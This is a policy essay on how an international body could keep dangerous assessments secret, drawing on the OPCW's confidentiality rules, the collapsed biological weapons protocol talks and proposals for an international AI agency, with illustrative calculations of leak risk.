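Diplomats have made one full attempt to copy the OPCW's confidentiality regime. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that outlaws biological weapons but has no means of checking whether states comply. The protocol would have created an organisation much like the OPCW, whose staff would visit laboratories and factories. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the text, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. More recent proposals for an international AI agency cite the OPCW or the IAEA mainly for their inspections. An assessment body would find their secrecy rules more useful, but many of those rules are written as if every secret belongs to a state.

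### The draft protocol on biological weapons

The negotiators based their confidentiality article on the OPCW's annex and mostly tightened it. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, compared the draft of February 2000 with the chemical rules clause by clause. These are the main differences:

| Subject | OPCW rules | Draft biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Which state may classify information | The state that supplied it, if the information is about that state | The state that supplied it or the state it describes |
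| Whose consent allows release | The state it describes | Both the supplier and the state it describes |
| Outside experts who need to read it | The Secretariat notifies the state concerned | The state concerned must consent |
| Staff secrecy agreements | End five years after employment | Never end |
| Records of who had access | Required | Required, and kept for ten years |

The draft would have helped a government that passed on a tip about another state by letting it classify the tip, which the OPCW's annex does not do. But it gave the accused state the same right, and the relevant paragraph did not settle what would happen if the two chose different classification levels.

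Pearson and Sims thought the negotiators had gone too far in places. The new organisation would be small and would have to borrow specialists for its investigations, but a state could prevent it from using them properly by refusing to let them read confidential material. The draft also barred staff from publishing articles, giving talks or appearing on television about their work without the Director-General's explicit approval. Pearson and Sims warned that the public would see the organisation as secretive and know little of its benefits.

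They also objected to a sentence that barred the organisation from handling any confidential information until its members had approved the rules. The objection was reasonable for an inspectorate because states had to submit their first declarations within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, and a dispute over the rules could have left nobody able to read those declarations. An assessment body has no such deadline, so it could refuse all papers until its rules were ready. It probably should, given that the Security Council's agreement on handling Iraq's declaration lasted about two days.

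One clause on staff under suspicion required the Director-General to tell anyone named in an allegation about it immediately. The OPCW's own policy already contained similar language, according to Pearson and Sims, yet the tribunal in Geneva later found that the OPCW had denied Brendan Whelan due process. Copying a fair procedure into a new treaty would therefore not be enough unless someone outside the secretariat could enforce it quickly.

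Members would still have received one another's declarations, but only if they submitted their own. According to *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), the chairman's final version left the negotiators' confidentiality wording almost unchanged apart from a penalty for late declarations. A state more than a year late with its first declarations, or six months late with an annual one, would automatically have lost access to everyone else's. This required no vote and no evidence from an intelligence service, so it would have been far easier to apply than a penalty for spying. However, it covered only failures to declare, so a government that declared on time and leaked other members' declarations would have kept its access.

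### Why the United States rejected it

By 25 July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the chairman's text as the basis for an agreement. That day the chief American negotiator told them that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) gives several reasons, including secrecy.

Mahley's main argument was that the chemical model did not suit biology. Making the ingredients of chemical weapons requires recognisable plants, and economics limits their number, so the OPCW can list them and visit them repeatedly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered what Mahley called an almost random selection of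 them, and teams would have visited a random sample of that selection. The US government had also studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley thought there was so little to gain that any loss of secrets was too much. A biological company's secrets can look harmless. For example, a plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment may be what makes the plant efficient. A company would have to cover up a great deal, and still couldn't be sure that visitors had inferred nothing. A competitor or hostile government could also present the covering up as evidence of guilt, and the company could clear itself only by revealing the secret.

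Biodefence, the work of protecting people against biological weapons, raised a harder problem. The United States had the largest declared programme and said it had the most to lose. If the protocol required states to declare only some of their biodefence work, a state making weapons could hide them in the undeclared part, but requiring states to declare everything would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable".

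Other governments cared less about the companies. Mahley quoted a delegation that wanted all mention of commercial secrets removed, because they were "the concern of only a few advanced countries". Some delegations also wanted to abolish export controls among the protocol's members. The United States refused to consider this, and better secrecy rules would not have settled the dispute.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered the speech point by point. They cited 11 practice visits that governments carried out between 1996 and 2000, at sites including vaccine plants in Iran and Britain or Brazil, a Swiss factory, and biodefence facilities in Spain and Australia. They concluded from these visits that the risk to secrets was minimal. No country could receive more than seven random visits a year, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration made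 about 22,000 inspections annually. They also quoted Mahley, who had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had lost no sensitive information through chemical inspections and was confident of achieving equal protection in biology before any protocol took effect.

That testimony is the strongest reply, because it came from the same official only ten months earlier. The practice visits are weaker evidence. The hosts had volunteered and generally wanted the protocol to succeed, and a visit can go smoothly even if an expert from a rival company would have learned something from it.

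The protocol's safeguards also made Mahley's other argument stronger. The visited state decided how much of a facility the team could see. With at most 90 random visits a year and an estimated 2,500 declared facilities, the average facility would have waited about 28 years for one:

2,500 ÷ 90 ≈ 28.

This meant that visits posed little threat to secrets but were also unlikely to catch anyone. Pearson and colleagues replied that the visits were meant to build confidence in declarations, and that a government breaking the rules could never be sure a visit would not expose it. They added that members could request separate investigations. The two sides mainly disagreed about how valuable that uncertainty was. Leonard, a former US ambassador, had told Congress two weeks before the speech that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security, according to the record of Mahley's testimony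 in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

An assessment body would avoid much of this argument because it would not need to visit factories, but the biodefence objection would be more serious for it. To judge how dangerous a new technique is, its staff would want to know what defenders have tried and where the defences fail. Governments would be reluctant to reveal that to an organisation whose members might include the attacker.

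A quarter of a century later, members of the convention are still negotiating about verification. According to CBW Events, delegates at the eighth session of their current working group were revising paragraphs on compliance and arranged to return to the Palais des Nations after hours to continue.

### Proposals for an AI agency

The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The treaty would limit the computing power used to train AI systems, track specialised AI chips, and ban research towards superintelligence.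 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification would risk leaking sensitive information.

Article XIII of their draft makes a technical body responsible for securing such information, and cites Article VII of the IAEA Statute as a precedent. But it lets the body's Director-General disclose information to reduce the risk of human extinction. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA gives its head such a broad power to warn the world. This power would stop a government from using originator control to block a warning, but governments might give the body less information if one official could publish it. Requiring a small panel to agree before any release would reduce that concern and still deny any single government a veto.

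The ban on research would create new secrets, because officials must tell scientists what they may not study, and a precise list of forbidden ideas would show a rival which ideas are promising. As a partial solution, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a list of approved methods to check the medium-sized training runs that the treaty would still allow. Such a list would reveal much less than a list of banned research, though researchers would still have to ask about anything new.

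*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes another proposal, in which Robinson (2025) wants the United Nations to convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, starting with talks between the United States and China and with a first version in place by 2028. The paper cites the IAEA and the OPCW for their verification work, and warns that international agreements are hard to enforce when governments are in conflict. An agency that verifies compliance must still decide what to do with a dangerous paper. The IAEA, best known for its inspections, twice declined to take custody of the Tinners' weapon plans.

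*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also names both agencies as models. It lists three common criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA: governments do not agree about the risk from AI, software is intangible, and the IAEA has failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar doubt about agreement, contrasting AI with the unified response to the atomic bombings of 1945.

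Intangibility is the most important of these criticisms for a body that holds assessments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA can be held to account because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Inspectors could look for uranium particles when Iran and the IAEA disagreed about documents, but if two experts disagree about whether an idea is dangerous, there may be no safe experiment to settle it. Other members would have to judge the experts' reasoning, which is what the body most wants to hide.

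The closest model for writing the assessments may be the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the review of nuclear analogies lists among the precedents scholars have used. It assesses research for governments, but it publishes its reports, so any scientist can point out a mistake. A body that kept its assessments confidential would have to do similar work without corrections from the wider scientific community.

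A narrower store might hold only a list of dangerous DNA sequences, which companies that make DNA to order can check each order against. If every company has its own copy, the list could leak through any company's staff or computers. A central service could instead keep the list and answer only yes or no, which is all the company needs to decide whether to stop an order. The information barriers that physicists designed for warheads work in a similar way. As with those barriers, the service would have to limit the number of questions, or a customer could reconstruct part of the list.

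### An invented assessment file

Suppose that six employees of an assessment body and three outside scientists write a 40-page paper without using any government's secrets. They combine published findings from several fields and conclude that a small group could cause a catastrophe more easily than governments had assumed. Thirty-five pages explain the consequences and what governments could do about them, and the other five contain reasoning that would help an attacker.

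Under the OPCW's rules, the first difficulty is that the paper has no state as its originator. No government supplied it and it describes no government's activities, so nobody has the right to classify it. The Director-General could try to classify it, and the OPCW's policy recognises that the organisation's internal work will generate confidential information, but the annex's test of damage does not mention harm to people in general. The draft biological protocol would not have helped, because it also gave the right to classify to a state that had supplied the information or was its subject.

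The IAEA's Statute would require staff to keep this paper secret. But the agency's own promise of secrecy is part of each state's safeguards agreement, and this paper doesn't arise from one, so no government could demand arbitration if it leaked.

The founders could fix this by making the body itself the originator. They would then have to decide who may lower the classification. If the Director-General decides alone, one person controls both the warning and the evidence for it. If every government that lent an expert has a veto, the paper could stay secret long after it stops being dangerous.

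The paper could also circulate too widely. The OPCW's rule that every member receives declarations would not automatically apply to it. But assessments would be the body's main product, and founders who copied the OPCW's annex would probably treat them the way it treats declarations. The body would then have to send all 40 pages to every member that asked, much as the OPCW sent out its Salisbury report with the formula in it.

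Copying the IAEA's practice of limiting circulation to its Board would help less than it seems. By Iran's count, more than 1,000 people could open the agency's reports. Limiting reports to the Board does little if each member government can share them with as many officials as it likes.

A five-year secrecy agreement like the OPCW's would also be too short. An author who left at 35 would be released from it at 40 but might remember the five dangerous pages for another forty years. An agreement with no time limit, like the one in the biological draft, would be better if national courts could enforce it.

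Finally, there is no obvious place to keep the paper. On-premises examination works because the owner already has the secret, but nobody owns the idea in the paper. Whichever government stored it would gain a secret it did not have before, and other governments would wonder whether that government's scientists were reading it. The IAEA could leave Libya's weapon drawings with a recognised nuclear power, but no government has an equivalent status for dangerous ideas about biology or AI.

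The OPCW's definition of information creates another difficulty because it includes information that is "incorrect, false or inaccurate". This makes sense for inspectors, since a wrong figure about a factory can still embarrass its owner. If the definition were applied to the paper, however, a mistaken assessment would get the same protection as a correct one. Governments might spend years and a great deal of money defending against something that could never happen, and the people able to explain the mistake would not be allowed to see the assessment.

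### Rules that would still work

The promise to collect as little as possible carries over, but the body would have to apply it before anyone writes the paper, by limiting what it asks of its authors. If governments need to know whether to restrict sales of some piece of equipment, the authors can answer that question and leave out other routes to the same disaster. They may be able to cut the five dangerous pages to two. In some cases the body should not commission a paper at all, because putting scattered clues together in one document would help an attacker more than it would help governments.

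Limiting access to named readers also works for assessments. The body holding them could apply the OPCW's need-to-know rule to governments too, by admitting a named official to a reading room for a stated purpose instead of giving a copy to a ministry. It should keep access records for as long as the paper is dangerous, which could be much longer than the ten years in the biological draft.

The OPCW uses codes to hide which factory a file describes. The body could extend this practice by encrypting the five pages and keeping the encrypted file in one country and the key in another, so that neither host could read the pages alone.

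Suppose each store has a 1 per cent chance of being robbed in a year. Over 20 years each has about an 18 per cent chance of losing its half, and a patient thief has about a 3 per cent chance of obtaining both:

(1 − 0.99^20)^2 ≈ 3 per cent.

If staff re-encrypt the pages with a new key every year and destroy the old key, a stolen half is useless unless the thief gets the matching half in the same year. The chance of a thief getting a matching pair within 20 years then falls to about 0.2 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that the thefts are unrelated. Splitting the file also lets either host stop everyone from reading it, so the body would need a spare key in a third country.

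The rule requiring separate audits may be the easiest to copy. The OPCW's auditors work under its Director-General, but an assessment body's auditors should report to its members. They would not need to read the assessments, because they could compare the access log with the list of named readers, check the seals and count the copies. Many governments could then check how the body handles its secrets without any more people reading them.

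### How many readers?

Even with good locks, every reader can remember the idea and repeat it. To extend the earlier calculation about the IAEA's reports on Iran over many years, suppose that each reader, acting independently, has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the paper in any year. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.999^(readers × years).

| Readers | Comparable group | Chance of a leak in one year | In 20 years |
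|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission | 2% | 33% |
| 35 | One per government on the IAEA's Board | 3% | 50% |
| 200 | About one per OPCW member | 18% | 98% |

The leak chance is again invented, so the percentages are not forecasts. Each of the 200 readers has about a 98 per cent chance of keeping the secret for 20 years, but at least one of them will almost certainly leak it. To keep the 20-year chance of a leak below 10 per cent, the body could admit at most five readers.

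The calculation leaves out former readers. If each of 20 places goes to a new person every four years, 100 people will have read the paper after 20 years, and those who have left can still talk about it. If former readers are as likely to leak as current ones, the number of reader-years rises from 400 to 1,200 and the chance of a leak from 33 per cent to about 70 per cent. Long terms are safer than frequent rotation, although governments usually like to share such posts around.

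The risks from different readers are also neither independent nor equal. Readers may use the same computer system, so one intrusion exposes the paper whether 20 people or 200 have permission to open it. They may share a grievance, as some of the OPCW's staff did over Douma. A foreign intelligence service will look for a reader who is in debt or has a careless assistant, and a short list of names gives it fewer people to check. Reducing the readership from 200 to 20 might make each remaining reader a more valuable target, so the real benefit could be smaller than the table suggests.

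Another omission is the chance that someone outside the body has the same idea. The invented paper uses published findings, so other people could combine them too. If that chance were 5 per cent a year, it would reach 64 per cent over 20 years, even without a leak. Secrecy would then mostly provide time to prepare, and that time would be wasted if nobody acted on the paper, so it would make sense to let more people who could build a defence read it.

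The calculation also treats all leaks as equally harmful. A reader who tells a journalist that the paper exists does less damage than one who sells its five pages, though even knowing that it exists might encourage someone to search for the idea. The calculation counts readers only as risks, although one of them may find a mistake that makes the whole paper unnecessary.

### The governments left out

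If a body had only 20 readers, most of its members would have to rely on those readers' judgement, and they would have good reason to object. When the Security Council gave its elected members an edited copy of Iraq's declaration, Syria sent it back. An excluded government might suspect the readers of exaggerating a danger to stop poorer countries from developing a technology, or of playing one down to protect their own companies. It might also fear that a reader's government would use the dangerous pages to build a weapon. The body could not disprove these suspicions by publishing the assessment.

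The biological negotiations show how strongly some governments feel about unequal treatment. Mahley complained that most visits would be to countries unlikely to be making weapons. Pearson and colleagues answered that no multilateral regime could succeed unless it treated rich and poor members alike, and called it "needlessly divisive" to sort states into likely cheats and everyone else. They were discussing who would have to accept visits, but governments would probably react the same way to a list of who may read the assessments.

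Scher and colleagues accept more inequality. In their AI treaty, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which they say makes it easier to change the rules quickly. Other states might join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and the coalition could put pressure on those that refused. Two powerful governments may well be able to enforce limits on computer chips this way. It is less clear that they could get other countries to believe a warning those countries were not allowed to read, particularly if acting on it meant giving up something valuable.

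Funding would be another difficulty. If only the readers' governments trust the body, they may have to pay for nearly all of it, and the largest contributor could then demand access for more of its officials. Pearson and colleagues report that earlier versions of the biological protocol limited any one state's contribution to 25 per cent of the organisation's costs. A similar limit would reduce that pressure, but at least four governments would then have to be willing to pay.

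As a reasonable compromise, an assessment body could choose a panel of 20 readers the way the OPCW chooses its Confidentiality Commission, with four from each region serving in a personal capacity, but they would need technical knowledge and much longer terms. Every member government would receive the paper's conclusions, the measures it recommends, the number of readers who agreed, and as much of any dissent as the body could safely release. A government that distrusted the American reader might believe a warning that the Chinese and Brazilian readers also supported.

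The compromise has weaknesses. Readers who serve in a personal capacity may still brief their governments in private, and a government that loses an argument over a paper may try to replace its reader. The recommended measures could also reveal the idea. If the body asks every country to restrict one unusual product, people will ask why. It could recommend wider restrictions to make the reason harder to guess, but that would impose costs on industries unconnected to the danger.

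The case for starting small is still stronger, because a body can admit more readers later but cannot take back a paper it has already shown to 200 people. The IAEA's early history suggests that a narrow start need not be permanent. Its first safeguards rules, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, and governments extended them as they gained experience. An assessment body could likewise begin with papers whose release would do limited harm, and accept the most dangerous ones only after its auditors had reported for several years on how it handled the earlier ones.
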